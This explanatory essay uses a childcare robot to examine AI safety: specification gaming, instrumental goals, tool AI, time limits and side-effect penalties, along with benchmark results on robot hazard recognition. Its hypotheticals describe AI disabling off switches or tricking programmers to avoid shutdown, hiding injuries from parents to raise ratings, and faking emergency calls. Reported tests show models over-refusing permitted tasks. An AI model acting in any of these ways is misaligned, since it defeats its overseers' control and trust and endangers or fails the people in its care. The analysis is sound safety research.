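# Could a childcare robot be built safely? Narrow AI services and the risk from general-purpose learners

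## The question and the terms it uses

For more than a decade, AI safety researchers have argued over whether a machine that can learn almost any skill becomes safe once its owner gives it only one small job. Some think it does, or could with enough care, and that a world that uses machines for many small jobs might never need the all-purpose machine that people worry about. Others think the size of the job matters much less than what the machine can do. The argument quickly becomes abstract, so it helps to consider one example, a childcare robot.

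In an invented example, a household robot with arms, wheels, cameras and an internet connection is the only carer for two toddlers while their parents are out from noon until six. It has to give the children lunch, settle them for a nap, keep them off the stairs and hand them over unhurt. AI is already close to children of that age. The host of Brookings' *AI in the Nursery* (2026), a webinar on children from birth to three, listed baby monitors, parenting apps, smart bassinets and smart toys among the products that families now have around them. Products like these mostly assist an adult, whereas the robot in the example replaces one.

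People often confuse two questions. The first is whether a system with broad abilities can look after two children for an afternoon without doing harm in the house or far outside it. The second is whether the world would be safe from the other machines people might build. Even if the robot works, and thousands of other limited systems work just as well at driving, bookkeeping and drug design, someone elsewhere can still build a machine with broad abilities and an unlimited goal. The childcare robots' good record does nothing by itself to prevent that. And a world of very limited machines might be fairly safe even if nobody ever trusted a more general one with children. The answer to the first question therefore settles little about the second.

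### The terms

A *general-purpose learner* is a system that can acquire skills in many unrelated areas, including ones its makers did not plan for. Humans are the familiar example. The entry *Artificial General Intelligence* on Arbital, a site of AI safety explainers, compares humans with other animals. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, while a human can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure. People also drive cars and do algebra, which evolution had no chance to prepare them for.

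A *narrow system* can do only one kind of task. A chess program, for example, cannot book a flight, whatever instructions it is given. The Alignment Forum's glossary entry *Artificial general intelligence* attributes the difference between narrow and general systems to flexible learning, which a narrow system lacks and would need to take on an entirely new domain.

A *bounded task* is a job with limits on time, place, resources and permitted effects. The afternoon with the toddlers is one. It lasts six hours, in one house, with whatever is in the fridge, and it should have few lasting effects beyond two children being fed and some mess. The term describes only the job. A surgeon who babysits can still operate, and a general-purpose learner minding children still has all its other abilities. A small task therefore doesn't show that the system doing it is narrow.

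An *agent* is a system that chooses its own steps toward a goal in the world. A childcare robot has to be an agent, because no parent can specify in advance every movement it will need to make in an afternoon. An *open-ended agent* has a goal with no limit in time or scope. "Make as much money as possible" is a common example, but "keep these children safe" would also qualify if it had no end time and no restriction on means.

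The *specification* is the reward, instruction or rule that defines what counts as doing the job. It is always a stand-in for what people want, and a system that optimizes hard for it can fail to deliver what they want. Economists and AI researchers call this Goodhart's law. Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute who works on the safety of AI that would learn as the brain does, illustrates it in *The technical alignment problem* (revised 2026) with the story of a Soviet shoe factory. The factory's bonus depended on how many shoes it made from a limited supply of leather, so it made huge numbers of tiny ones. Byrnes also mentions a program that learned to survive at Tetris by pausing the game forever. A childcare robot rewarded when a microphone detected quiet would have the same problem, because a choking toddler can be as quiet as a sleeping one.

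Even a sensible reward can teach the wrong goal, because several goals can fit the same training record. Byrnes points out that a penalty for lying is indistinguishable from a penalty for getting caught lying if every lie in the record was caught. Likewise, a robot that loses points for each fall on camera may learn to prevent falls or to prevent footage of them.

Byrnes accepts that a clever enough robot would know what the parents meant, but argues that understanding an intention is different from adopting it. Chatbots now mostly follow instructions in a common-sense way, as Byrnes grants, but Byrnes attributes this to their having learned mainly by imitating human text and does not expect the benefit to carry over to systems that learn mainly from reward. This is a prediction about a kind of machine that does not yet fully exist, and readers who think future robots will develop from chatbots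 have reason to give it less weight.

### Instrumental goals and the six o'clock limit

The worry about giving a capable agent even a modest goal rests on *instrumental goals*, which are things sought because they help with almost any aim, such as resources and staying switched on. In *Instrumental Convergence*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare this to how drivers with different destinations nearly all have to stop for fuel. On this argument, even an agent that is indifferent to people rather than malicious can take what they need or get in the way of their decisions.

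Byrnes traces the reasoning of an AI that has the goal of curing cancer and sees its programmer open a laptop to reprogram it. The AI considers letting this happen, predicts that cancer is then less likely to be cured, and drops the idea. It then considers tricking the programmer, predicts that it could carry on with the work, and keeps that plan. It reaches this plan without anyone having given it a wish to survive, because the argument requires only a preference about how the future turns out and an ability to plan flexibly toward it.

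The same problem can arise with toddlers instead of cancer patients. Suppose a robot's specification is that two toddlers are unhurt at six o'clock. At two, a parent is alarmed by something on the video feed and reaches for the remote off switch. If the robot predicts that shutdown would leave the toddlers alone for an hour while the parent drives home, plans that include shutdown score badly, and plans that disable the switch can score better.

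This also threatens the usual way of fixing mistakes, in which developers train a system, watch what it does and, if they dislike the result, switch it off, change the reward and start again. Byrnes expects that routine to work well for some time, then fail once systems plan well enough to treat the developer's intervention as an obstacle to get around. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, raised a similar difficulty in a conversation with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Tallinn proposed "tripwires", automatic mechanisms that would shut a system down if its behaviour strayed and that would have to stay hidden from it.

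A time limit weakens all this, for a reason that a little arithmetic brings out. Suppose an agent makes progress at rate *r*, and that spending the first *s* hours gathering resources would raise the rate to *R*. Over *T* hours, working straight through yields *rT* and gathering first yields *R*(*T* − *s*). Gathering pays only if

*T* > *sR* / (*R* − *r*).

If extra resources double an agent's rate of progress, acquiring them helps only if it takes less than half the available time. A robot with six hours therefore gains nothing from preparation that takes three hours or more, whereas an agent with a year could sensibly spend several months acquiring money, computers and influence. Byrnes similarly argues that instrumental goals come mainly from preferences about outcomes at least weeks or months away, because preparation takes time to produce a net gain.

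The time limit does less, however, to prevent actions that take little time. Disabling the off switch might take a minute and protect four hours of work, so it would still be well worth doing within the limit. The limit also has to be part of the goal that the system acquired in training. If the manufacturer rewards the robot for its total performance over hundreds of afternoons, the robot may well plan past six o'clock, whatever the parents told it.

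People disagree about how much control designers have over this. In a comment on the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Book Review* (Slate Star Codex, 2019), the AI researcher David Krueger argued that they have a good deal. Krueger thought it possible to build "myopic" systems, which give no weight to later consequences and so have no reason to influence the world for a future reward. Krueger also took seriously the chance that agent-like behaviour could emerge in systems that nobody intended as agents, though at the time this was only a hypothesis. Byrnes objects that a system with no preferences about the future would not accomplish much and would lose out to a competitor's system that had them. But Byrnes does not conclude that every powerful system must care only about outcomes. Humans also care about rules, manners and promises, and they still built science and a world economy. Byrnes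 thinks an AI could have a similar mixture, but says that nobody yet knows how to produce it.

### Specialists and learners

Whether the robot is a narrow system or a general-purpose learner matters more than anything else about its design. The clearest account of the difference comes from an argument between two people who agree on a good deal. Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University, said in a podcast interview that no AI would ever do everything people might want. Richards started from the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning algorithm beats all others across all possible tasks. Richards allowed that the tasks people care about are a small part of that set, and that a machine could be as general as a human being. But Richards argued that a system must still favor some tasks over others, and did not believe that one system would predict how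 proteins fold, manage traffic, develop new materials and also chat about your grandmother's visit.

Steven Byrnes (2022), in *Response to Blake Richards*, replied that Richards was picturing a trained specialist with a very long list of skills. Asked to fold proteins, a system as general as a competent human would download AlphaFold, the protein-structure program from Google DeepMind. If AlphaFold did not exist, the system would read the papers and textbooks and set about inventing it. Byrnes argued that Richards's list becomes much less absurd if the machine has to *build a system* that folds proteins or manages traffic, rather than do these things itself. He gave the example of the mathematician John von Neumann as a young adult, with the relevant literature, a cluster of computers, money and thirty years. Von Neumann might well have produced a protein predictor, a robot traffic guard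 or a factory for new materials. These products have almost no expertise in common, but the work of figuring out what would solve each problem and getting it built overlaps a great deal.

Suppose a toddler locks the bathroom door from the inside while the childcare robot is looking after the children. If a specialist model's training didn't cover anything similar, the most it can do is call the parents. A general-purpose learner looks up the make of the lock, works out how to open it from the hall, and if that fails, finds and pays a locksmith. Most parents would prefer the second robot at that moment, but in handling an ordinary household problem it has also taught itself to open locks and spent money outside the house.

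Some readers think the contrast is overdrawn. One commenter on Byrnes's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) called the difference smooth and quantitative, arguing that language models given longer memories, more senses, a robot body and better reasoning would come to look like a new intelligent species without ever crossing a boundary. Byrnes had already conceded in *Response to Blake Richards* that there is no sharp line, and maintained only that some possible systems are clearly on the far side. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* gives the example of a system that writes a business plan, founds the company and grows it over several years to a billion dollars in annual revenue, without human intervention.

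The commenter is probably right about how such systems will arrive, and this creates a problem for manufacturers. A childcare model that improves with each release could become a general-purpose learner without any single release marking the change. Testing would not easily show whether this had happened. Byrnes, in another discussion, described the ability in question as figuring out a new domain on the fly, and hardly any single task tests it, because the system may already know the task. If a robot opens the bathroom door in a trial, an observer can't tell whether it worked out how on the spot or had seen many such doors in training.

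### Tool AI

The hope of getting a capable system's benefits without an agent's dangers predates these posts. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the phrase "tool AI" to Karnofsky's discussions with Tallinn in 2011. The phrase reached a wider audience in May 2012, when Karnofsky published a long critique of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), where Yudkowsky worked. The critique's second objection, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute had neglected the distinction between a tool and an agent.

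Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than a person can but does not pursue a goal. Tools and agents both begin by calculating which action would do best on some measure, given the data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it along with the alternatives and their likely consequences, and a person decides what to do. Karnofsky distinguished tools from "oracles", which have goals of their own and which their builders confine and question. On this view, a tool does not need to be confined because it has no goals that would lead it to try to escape.

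Yudkowsky soon replied that a planner that works in any domain searches an enormous space of plans, and must choose which to show and which of their countless consequences to mention. Choosing well, he argued, requires much the same understanding of what people care about as a safe agent would need, so the hard part of the problem remains. He also distrusted the analogy with Google Maps, which is far less complex than a brain. Even the algorithm that won the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, blended 107 others, and it was hard to tell why it made any given prediction.

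The reply is a good argument that tools also have the specification problem, but a weaker argument that they are no safer than agents, because a person decides whether to act on a tool's plan and can refuse. How much protection this gives depends on whether the person can understand the plan.

A tool AI, which displays options for a person to choose from, is poorly suited to childcare. If a toddler is climbing a bookcase, the robot may have to act before a parent across town can choose an option. A later form of Karnofsky's idea does allow the AI to act. In Alexander's account, tool AI combined with the economist Robin Hanson's picture of many specialised AIs comes close to the services model that Eric Drexler (2019) proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence*. In that model, general ability comes from a collection of systems that each deliver a bounded result.

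## What looking after toddlers asks of a machine

The childcare robot works from noon to six in one home, looking after two children, and the parents could describe its purpose in a few words. None of this restricts what can happen during those six hours. Suppose that Ruth is nearly three, Sam is eighteen months old, and the afternoon goes somewhat worse than usual.

### One afternoon

Lunch is pasta, cheese and grapes. The robot has to notice that the pasta is too hot, cut each grape lengthwise into quarters because a whole one can block a small child's windpipe, and get Sam into a high chair while he arches his back. If a parent mentioned on the way out that Sam had a rash after eating egg last week, the robot has to remember this when it finds a quiche in the fridge. Ruth says she is full and then asks for pudding. The robot has to decide how much lunch is enough, and whether a child who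 refuses lunch gets a biscuit.

At one o'clock Sam naps while Ruth, who no longer naps, stays up, so one robot has to look after children in two rooms. It has to lower Sam into his cot without waking him, then watch him through a camera while keeping Ruth off the stairs. It may need to know that he settles only with a particular toy rabbit, and that the rabbit is in the washing machine. If he wakes and cries, it has to choose how long to wait before going in. Parents have strong views on this, which they often forget to tell a babysitter.

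At three o'clock, Sam and Ruth both want the same truck, and Sam bites Ruth. The robot must avoid blaming anyone unless it saw who did what. It has to separate them without pulling either by the hand, because a sharp tug can partly dislocate a toddler's elbow, a common injury called nursemaid's elbow. Ruth can follow an explanation about biting, but Sam knows perhaps twenty words and needs a calm voice and a different toy. If Sam hadn't bitten Ruth, the best response might have been to do nothing, because children learn to share partly by squabbling.

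Then Sam finds a grape under the table and chokes on it. If he is coughing hard, first-aid courses teach parents to let him cough. If he goes silent and cannot breathe, they teach up to five sharp blows between the shoulder blades, then up to five abdominal thrusts, and a call for an ambulance if the blockage stays. The robot has seconds to tell which case it is. If Sam can't breathe, it has to hit him hard, which it must not do at any other time, and it can't watch Ruth while it helps him.

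Suppose a woman rings the bell while a robot is alone with the children. She says that she is their aunt and that their mother has had an accident, which may be true. The robot can compare her face with photographs, ask her something only family would know and phone the parents, preferably without revealing that there is no adult in the house. If the parents don't answer, a careful babysitter would keep the door shut, but would open it at once if there were smoke in the hall.

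A manufacturer could train a robot for each of these moments, since parents and first-aid instructors already know what to do in them. But the moments can overlap, as when the bell rings while Sam is eating. Fifty familiar hazards make 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 possible groups of three. In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026), roboticists describe a robot that has handled lamps and glassware but now finds a lamp cord caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of a table. They want makers to ask whether a robot stays safe in situations it has never met, including those in which it cannot finish the job, as well as whether it does a known task safely.

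### What to reward

The robot's maker needs a way to judge how well the robot looks after a child, both to train it and to decide whether it is fit to sell. Few parents could write down everything they want, so the maker will be tempted to judge it by something easy to record.

One candidate measure of good care is the absence of crying. A choking child may be silent, but the measure also fails in everyday care. Toddlers cry when someone takes the scissors away, turns off the television or puts them down for a nap they need. A robot rewarded for avoiding tears will learn to leave them the scissors, keep the television on and skip the nap. Worse, over months it could reduce crying by withholding comfort. A child whose crying brings no comfort may come to cry less, and the parents would then lose their best signal that something hurts.

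If a childcare robot is judged by the number of injuries, its surest way to score well is to keep the toddlers strapped into their high chairs all afternoon. Forbidding climbing, running and the garden would also lower the count. But children learn to walk and climb by falling over, so parents accept some bruises, though hardly any could say how many. The count also misses harm that nobody has noticed by the end of the day, such as a child's new fear of the robot.

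Rewarding the robot for a high rating from the parents would give it a reason to mislead the people who are meant to check on it. The parents are out while the robot works, so their rating reflects what they find when they get home and what the robot tells them. Clean faces, a few cheerful video clips and a biscuit just before the parents return would all raise the rating, and so would leaving a fall from the sofa out of the report.

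When the maker adds the measures into one score, the weights determine how the robot trades one measure against another, even though nobody chose those trades. Suppose the maker subtracts one point for each minute of crying and sixty for each bruise, and adds a hundred for a five-star rating. The robot will then accept a bruise that is sure to happen to prevent seventy minutes of crying. If Ruth's fall would lose it the fifth star, hiding the fall raises its score by 100 points, or by 160 if the bruise also goes uncounted.

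Parents judge human babysitters by much the same crude signs, and it mostly works. A babysitter already knows many things the parents want but never asked for, and usually wants them too. A robot whose model learned from human writing would know much of this, but as Byrnes argued about intentions in general, knowing what the parents want is different from wanting it.

### A story about a robot and a baby

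*The Robot and the Baby* (McCarthy, 2004), a story by the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", gives a fictional robot explicit numerical values of this kind. It is set late in the twenty-first century, when 11 million household robots are at work. Legislators feared that children would grow up regarding robots as people, so they adopted a "not-a-person principle". The robot R781 therefore looks like a giant metal spider, has a slightly repellent metallic voice and does not speak to children under eight. Congress has put off childcare robots for twenty-five years, so household robots may look after babies only in emergencies.

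R781 works for Eliza Rambo, who is addicted to alcohol and crack and neglects her son Travis. He is twenty-three months old, very small, cold to the touch and refusing his bottle. The robot tells her Travis will die without human love. She swears at it and tells it to love the baby itself. R781 then works through the values its makers gave it.

| Outcome or action | Value |
|---|---|
| Informing the authorities about anything the owner says or does | −1.02 |
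| A person comes to believe that a robot is a person | −0.900 |
| Travis dies | −0.883 |
| Simulating love for Travis | +0.902 |

Robots in the story cannot love, so R781 interprets the order as an instruction to simulate love. It calculates that simulating love to save Travis outweighs the rule against passing for a person by 0.002. It covers itself with a blanket, makes a face like a Barbie doll's, and uses a female voice with a mother's intonation. When it picks the baby up, he drinks.

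The other rows of the table are more disturbing than the narrow margin. Travis's death carries a smaller penalty than a child's mistaken belief about robots, so without his mother's outburst R781 would have followed the rule and let him die. It could not call child welfare either, partly because she had forbidden it and partly because privacy campaigners had lobbied for a penalty on such calls larger than the one for his death. Each penalty had a respectable reason, but apparently nobody had compared them.

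Rambo throws the robot out and tells it to take the baby, Travis, with it. On the street it refuses to hand him to the police, because his mother has not authorised anyone to touch him. A parent would want this rule if a stranger came to the door claiming to be the child's aunt, but here it keeps a dying child from people who could help. A committee finds that R781 did not malfunction. Its members learn that raising the penalty for simulating a human by 0.05 would prevent a repeat, but they cannot agree on whether to do it. They also learn that once R781 calculates that Travis would barely survive without it, the rule against simulating a human will again take priority and the robot will stop caring for him. They vote ten to five to order it to go on caring for Travis and for no other baby.

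McCarthy gives the principle some support. Five years later in the story, the law allows childcare robots, and many children grow up more attached to their robot nannies than to their parents, much as the opponents had feared. The makers respond with somewhat severe nannies that become nicer the nicer the parents are. But the rule against resembling a person also did harm, since Travis winced whenever the spider-like robot spoke, and a machine too unpleasant to love is poorly equipped to comfort a child.

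The story now looks optimistic about how easily engineers could find the cause of a robot's behaviour. They download R781's reasoning and find the responsible coefficient almost at once. Current robots' behaviour comes from a very large number of learned parameters, so their makers have no single coefficient to find.

### Objections to robot nannies, and replies

Noel Sharkey and Amanda Sharkey, in *The Crying Shame of Robot Nannies* (2010), made a case much like that of the story's legislators. They worried most about attachment, the bond through which a small child comes to rely on particular adults for comfort. Children who never form one, as has happened in badly understaffed orphanages, can have lasting difficulties with emotions and relationships. The Sharkeys feared that leaving children with robots for long enough could cause similar damage. They also raised concerns about deceiving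 children, privacy, the use of restraint and who would be responsible for mistakes.

R781's disguise, which is based on real research on infant monkeys, shows why the first concern is hard to test. In the psychologist Harry Harlow's experiments, the infants clung to a soft cloth dummy even when a wire one supplied the milk, yet monkeys that grew up with only a dummy for company behaved very abnormally as adults. The comfort was visible immediately but the damage appeared much later, so a robot maker who measured only how calm children were on the day would miss any similar harm.

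Some roboticists thought the alarm excessive. *Dry Your Eyes* (2010), by David Feil-Seifer and Maja Matarić, defended robots that add to human care instead of replacing it, and Joanna Bryson replied with *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage* (2010). The evidence on attachment comes largely from severe and prolonged deprivation, so it supports a warning against robots as main carers much better than a warning against one afternoon with a robot. The effect on the child also depends on what the robot replaces. Travis was better off with R781 than with his mother as she then was, but a child moved from a good nursery to a robot's care would lose something.

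The problem with the replies is that parents can easily go from using the robot for one afternoon to using it for five. Each extra session is convenient because the robot costs little to run and is always available, and its task sets no limit on how much they use it.

The Sharkeys' other objections apply from the first hour. Keeping Ruth off the stairs sometimes means holding her against her will. Soothing Sam in a tender voice means showing affection the machine may not feel, and watching both children properly means filming their home. Human babysitters also restrain children and sometimes fake enthusiasm, but a parent can ask them why they did something, and a court can hold them responsible.

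### What robots could do by late 2026

Until recently, engineers programmed most robots for a few repetitive sequences. Newer ones often run a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that turns camera images and a plain-language instruction into movements. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Google's latest, which controls an entire humanoid robot. When asked to put a watering can in a green bin on a bottom shelf, the robot walks to the table, picks up the can, carries it a few steps to the shelf and puts it in the bin. With five-fingered hands, it can tie knots and seal a ziplock bag. A second model monitors the room, plans the steps and directs the first. Together they can now manage tasks lasting several minutes, but the afternoon with the toddlers lasts six hours. Parada also acknowledges that the robots need to move faster.

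The planning model still has trouble judging how far along a job is. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) asked it to sort video frames into five bands of progress, from just begun to nearly finished, and it chose the right band 57.4% of the time. It was much better at identifying when something happened, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. An error of that size matters little when pouring coffee, but it matters more when looking after a toddler, who can fall off a sofa in less than a second.

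General chat models can also drive robots without special training. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *LEASH* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra put a block in a bowl reliably in one early trial but did badly at fitting a puzzle piece into place. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found that such models could not yet control a humanoid without a separately trained movement system, though on a good run one could pick a plate off a counter and set it on a stove. These results matter for childcare because the same model that moves the plate can also discuss a rash or look up information about a lock, which makes it a general-purpose learner, or close to one, that can control a robot.

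*Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind's published description of the planning model, tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, including any where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death or injury. Looking after toddlers is clearly such work.

### Whether robots recognise danger

Traditional robot safety was mostly about avoiding collisions. A household robot also needs what researchers call *semantic safety*, which is common sense such as knowing that a soft toy does not belong on a hot stove. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) built a test of this called ASIMOV, described in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They started with ordinary scenes filmed by robots and people. One model proposed a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change. The first model then wrote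 instructions for the new scene, some sensible and some not, and people voted on which were undesirable. Another part of the test used hospital injury reports. A model's score was how often it agreed with the human answers.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed 83.6% of the time without any written rules. The researchers then put "constitutions", lists of rules in plain English, in front of each question. The best list raised agreement to 87.7%, cutting the error rate from about one in six to one in eight. Their headline figure of 84.3% averages that result with one from a harsher trial, in which they told the model to treat good as bad but still obey its rules. In that trial, the model scored 80.9% with the best list and 33.6% without rules, although this comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the rules, because the model without them had to answer a vaguer question. Written rules seem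 to help mainly when someone has corrupted the model's judgement, and less when it is working normally.

The winning list had 128 rules and almost 300,000 characters, about the length of a short novel, so no parent would check it. Rules also misfired in live trials with another constitution, where the model objected to cutting a banana because it classed the banana as a fragile item.

AI models have been better at recognising danger in written descriptions than at predicting the effects of an action or spotting risks on video. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents a second version of the test, with cases such as a three-year-old who has a pill from a grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The three leading models of the time named the likeliest injury in over 90% of the written scenarios, but the best score for predicting how a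 particular action would change the risk was 74%. GPT-5's accuracy in recognising risks was 40 points lower on short videos than on text. Models also had to judge the last moment at which someone could still have stepped in, and the best of them was wrong by up to three-quarters of a second on average. Smaller, faster models generally did worse, and a robot that cannot wait for a distant computer has to rely on them.

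Newer models are better, but they have trouble telling when caution is needed. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models on 1,632 robot situations, asking each to choose a response, such as going ahead, refusing, asking a question, adding precautions or calling a human. To pass, a model also had to identify the hazard and propose a workable next step. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 56.1% of single-image cases and 61.5% of sequences. It never went ahead with a harmful request, but in 49.2% of the single-image cases where it should simply have proceeded, it refused, asked a question or added restrictions. A home robot that behaved this way might call the parents about harmless objects.

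Cui and colleagues also trained two small models on 40,000 examples of good decisions. The models' overall scores rose, and neither still went ahead in sequences where it should have held back. But they now held back in 71.9% of the sequences where going ahead was right, and they handed over to a human too early in cases that a robot could have fixed by itself.

Tests that let models act give less reassuring results. Zhu and colleagues had general models control a robot arm in 92 simulated tasks and 13 real ones. They counted both actual damage and obvious danger, such as a knife passing over a hand, as harm. In simulation, the harm rate ranged from 9% for Gemini 4 Argon to 61% for the weakest model. On the real arm, the best models caused harm in two of the thirteen tasks and the worst in ten. In one failure that could have happened at Sam's lunch, Claude Opus 5.5 put a pear on the plate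 of a user who had mentioned a pear allergy one step earlier. The stronger models rarely made memory errors, but a childcare robot would have to remember such details for six hours.

A model's judgement in conversation may also fail to carry over to its control of a robot. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) includes a simulation study of seven leading models. They refused 73% of harmful robot instructions given as text requests, but only 25% when they had to write a program for the robot and 18–19% when they commanded its movements directly. A manufacturer who questioned a model about child safety would therefore learn little about how it would control a robot.

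### Force limits, stops and second opinions

Factories have long kept people safe around robots by limiting the robots' force and speed and keeping them at a distance. International standards cover these physical hazards, and one from 2016 gives guidance on limiting force when robots work beside people. Such measures would prevent a robot from crushing Sam's fingers but not from gently handing him a cup of bleach, so Zhu and colleagues added a layer of checks on what the robot's actions mean. A second, faster model reviews the task, each proposed movement, and hard-to-reverse steps such as opening the gripper. With these checks, GPT-6 Astra's harm rate in simulation fell from 11% to zero, and four of the five models on the real arm caused no harm in thirteen runs.

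Thirteen runs is a small sample. A robot that did harm in one run out of five, on average, would still complete thirteen runs without harm about 5% of the time. The checks also did not stop the models from avoiding tasks near people. On the real arm, the four strongest models never managed to move a cleaver around a person's hand or pass someone a small knife, and often did not try, although two of them, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, had rarely declined such tasks in simulation. A nursery robot does not need to hand over knives, but a general reluctance to move near people would be a problem because the job consists of lifting, feeding and dressing children.

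The same conflict affects the simplest safeguard. Parada counts it as progress that Google's planning model can stop a robot safely when someone comes too close, as standards for robots that work beside people require. A toddler would probably trigger that stop repeatedly, for example by hugging the robot's leg. Force limits low enough to make every touch harmless could also prevent the robot from delivering the blows that clear Sam's windpipe. The manufacturer could lift the limits for emergencies, but then the children's safety would depend on the robot telling choking from coughing.

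## Limiting the goal and the side effects

Force limits and safety stops restrict how a robot moves. A maker could also restrict the robot's goal, in the hope that a robot with a very small goal will have no reason to do anything drastic. Suppose the maker replaces the sum of crying, bruises and star ratings with the simplest reward it can devise, which is 1 if both toddlers are unhurt at six o'clock and 0 otherwise. The robot can never get more than 1, and it gains nothing from a longer shift or a third child to look after.

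### Pushing up the odds

Suppose the robot can choose between two plans, with invented probabilities for illustration. With ordinary care, both children are unhurt at six with probability 0.9995. In the second plan, the robot calls the emergency services at noon, falsely reports that Sam has stopped breathing, and makes up new symptoms whenever the paramedics try to leave. Having paramedics in the living room all afternoon raises the probability to 0.9997. Because the reward is either 1 or 0, the expected reward equals the probability, so a robot that maximises expected reward chooses the second plan for a gain of 0.0002. Someone else may wait longer for an ambulance, but the reward doesn't include that delay.

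Nate Soares made the same point in a talk at Google, using the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose Mickey programs the broom to score 1 for a full cauldron and 0 for an empty one. The broom will keep fetching water even after the cauldron looks full, because it is never quite certain that it has succeeded. There might be a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim, so as long as the broom has effort to spare, it can raise the probability of success a little by adding another bucket. Soares blames the instruction to maximise an expected score, which gives the broom no natural stopping point even though the score cannot exceed 1.

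Yudkowsky's definition of a "task-directed AGI" on Arbital addresses this worry. Such a system would carry out limited jobs that people give it, instead of pursuing an open-ended goal of its own. A job counts as a task only if it is limited in space and time and a limited amount of effort is enough to fulfil it as completely as possible. Looking after the toddlers until six meets the first two conditions. It fails the third under the 1-or-0 reward, because one more precaution can always raise the expected reward.

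Yudkowsky's strawberry problem takes the idea further by asking a system to put two strawberries on a plate that are identical cell for cell, though not molecule for molecule, without causing a catastrophe. The request is tiny, but a system could fulfil it only by inventing very powerful biotechnology, which it must then use for nothing else. Childcare is easier because ordinary people already do it well with ordinary means. A childcare robot would have dangerous abilities only if its maker chose a general-purpose learner for other reasons, such as dealing with a locked bathroom door.

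No robot could tell 0.9995 from 0.9997, because the errors in any learned estimate would be far larger than the gap, but this doesn't help much. A robot that scores thousands of plans and takes the highest will tend to pick one whose chances it has overestimated, and it is most likely to misjudge strange plans because it has seen so few of them. A better objection is that current robots rarely choose by searching through thousands of plans. A model that learned mainly from human examples will mostly propose what people do, and Drexler argues that even strong optimisation narrows a system's behaviour when the task is bounded. So the argument applies to the childcare robot only to the extent that it searches widely and picks by score.

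The maker could forbid false emergency calls, but the robot would then choose its next-best plan. Several researchers have therefore looked for limits that do not depend on foreseeing each bad plan.

### The six o'clock deadline

The simplest limit is a finite time horizon. The robot maximises *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₜ, where *t* is six o'clock, and rewards after that don't count. Slow preparation is then no longer worthwhile, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

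AI safety researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah disagreed about how much protection a bounded goal gives in an online discussion of Drexler's services model. Shah had said that a service could be a fully rational maximiser as long as its goal was bounded. Ngo asked what such a service would do if it saw that it could seize many more resources and use them to fulfil that goal. He argued that a service that left the resources alone would not be rational by its own standard, while one that seized them looks unsafe and no longer fits Drexler's description of a service that uses bounded resources.

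Shah replied that the service would seize the resources. Shah meant to limit the service's time, not the reward it could earn. The hope was that no service could seize many resources and use them effectively before time ran out.

This is a large concession, because it means that the bounded goal does not remove the motive and that safety depends on a lack of opportunity. The robot's opportunities depend on its abilities and on what its owners have connected it to. With a phone, it can have paramedics in the house within minutes. With the parents' bank details, it could soon hire three more babysitters, and a much more capable system might find faster and stranger things to do. A robot with no phone, money or internet connection can do none of this, but it also cannot call for help when Sam is choking. Ngo's further doubt was that a system able to do any task would need to plan over very long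 periods. Shah thought this depended on whether people could divide long tasks into short ones.

The deadline also means that the robot's goal doesn't count anything that happens afterwards. An adult's sleeping pill at noon might keep both children still until six, and the goal would not count Sam becoming ill at eight. The maker could include injuries that appear within a week, but the robot would then have a reason to influence events throughout that week, including whether the parents take Sam to a doctor who would record the injury.

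### Penalties for side effects

Another approach is to let the robot pursue its goal but penalize it for every change the job did not require. Nobody can list all the side effects a robot could cause during an afternoon in a family home, so the penalty has to be based on a general measure of disruption.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed one called attainable utility preservation, or AUP. It rests on the observation that disruptive actions usually affect an agent's ability to do many unrelated things. A broken vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, and spilt paint with every goal that needs a clean floor. The designer therefore gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which it does not pursue. For each one, the agent estimates *Q*, the total reward it could still collect if it took a certain action now and afterwards did its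 best at that goal. It then compares this with the *Q* it would have if it did nothing for a moment:

penalty = |*Q*₁(action) − *Q*₁(nothing)| + |*Q*₂(action) − *Q*₂(nothing)| + …

adjusted reward = ordinary reward − *λ* × penalty / scale

The scale is usually the sum of all the *Q*s for doing nothing, and *λ* sets how cautious the agent is.

In a simple example, each plan is one action and the robot has two auxiliary goals, keeping the house tidy and being able to summon help. Each goal has a *Q* of 10 if the robot does nothing, so the scale is 20. Making lunch dirties the kitchen a little and lowers the first *Q* to 9.8. The ambulance plan brings muddy boots into the house and makes emergency operators distrust the robot, so the two *Q*s fall to 7 and 4. With *λ* at 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, ordinary care scores 0.9995 − 0.0067, or about 0.993. The ambulance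 plan scores 0.9997 − 0.30, or about 0.70, so its gain in safety is now far too small to justify the call.

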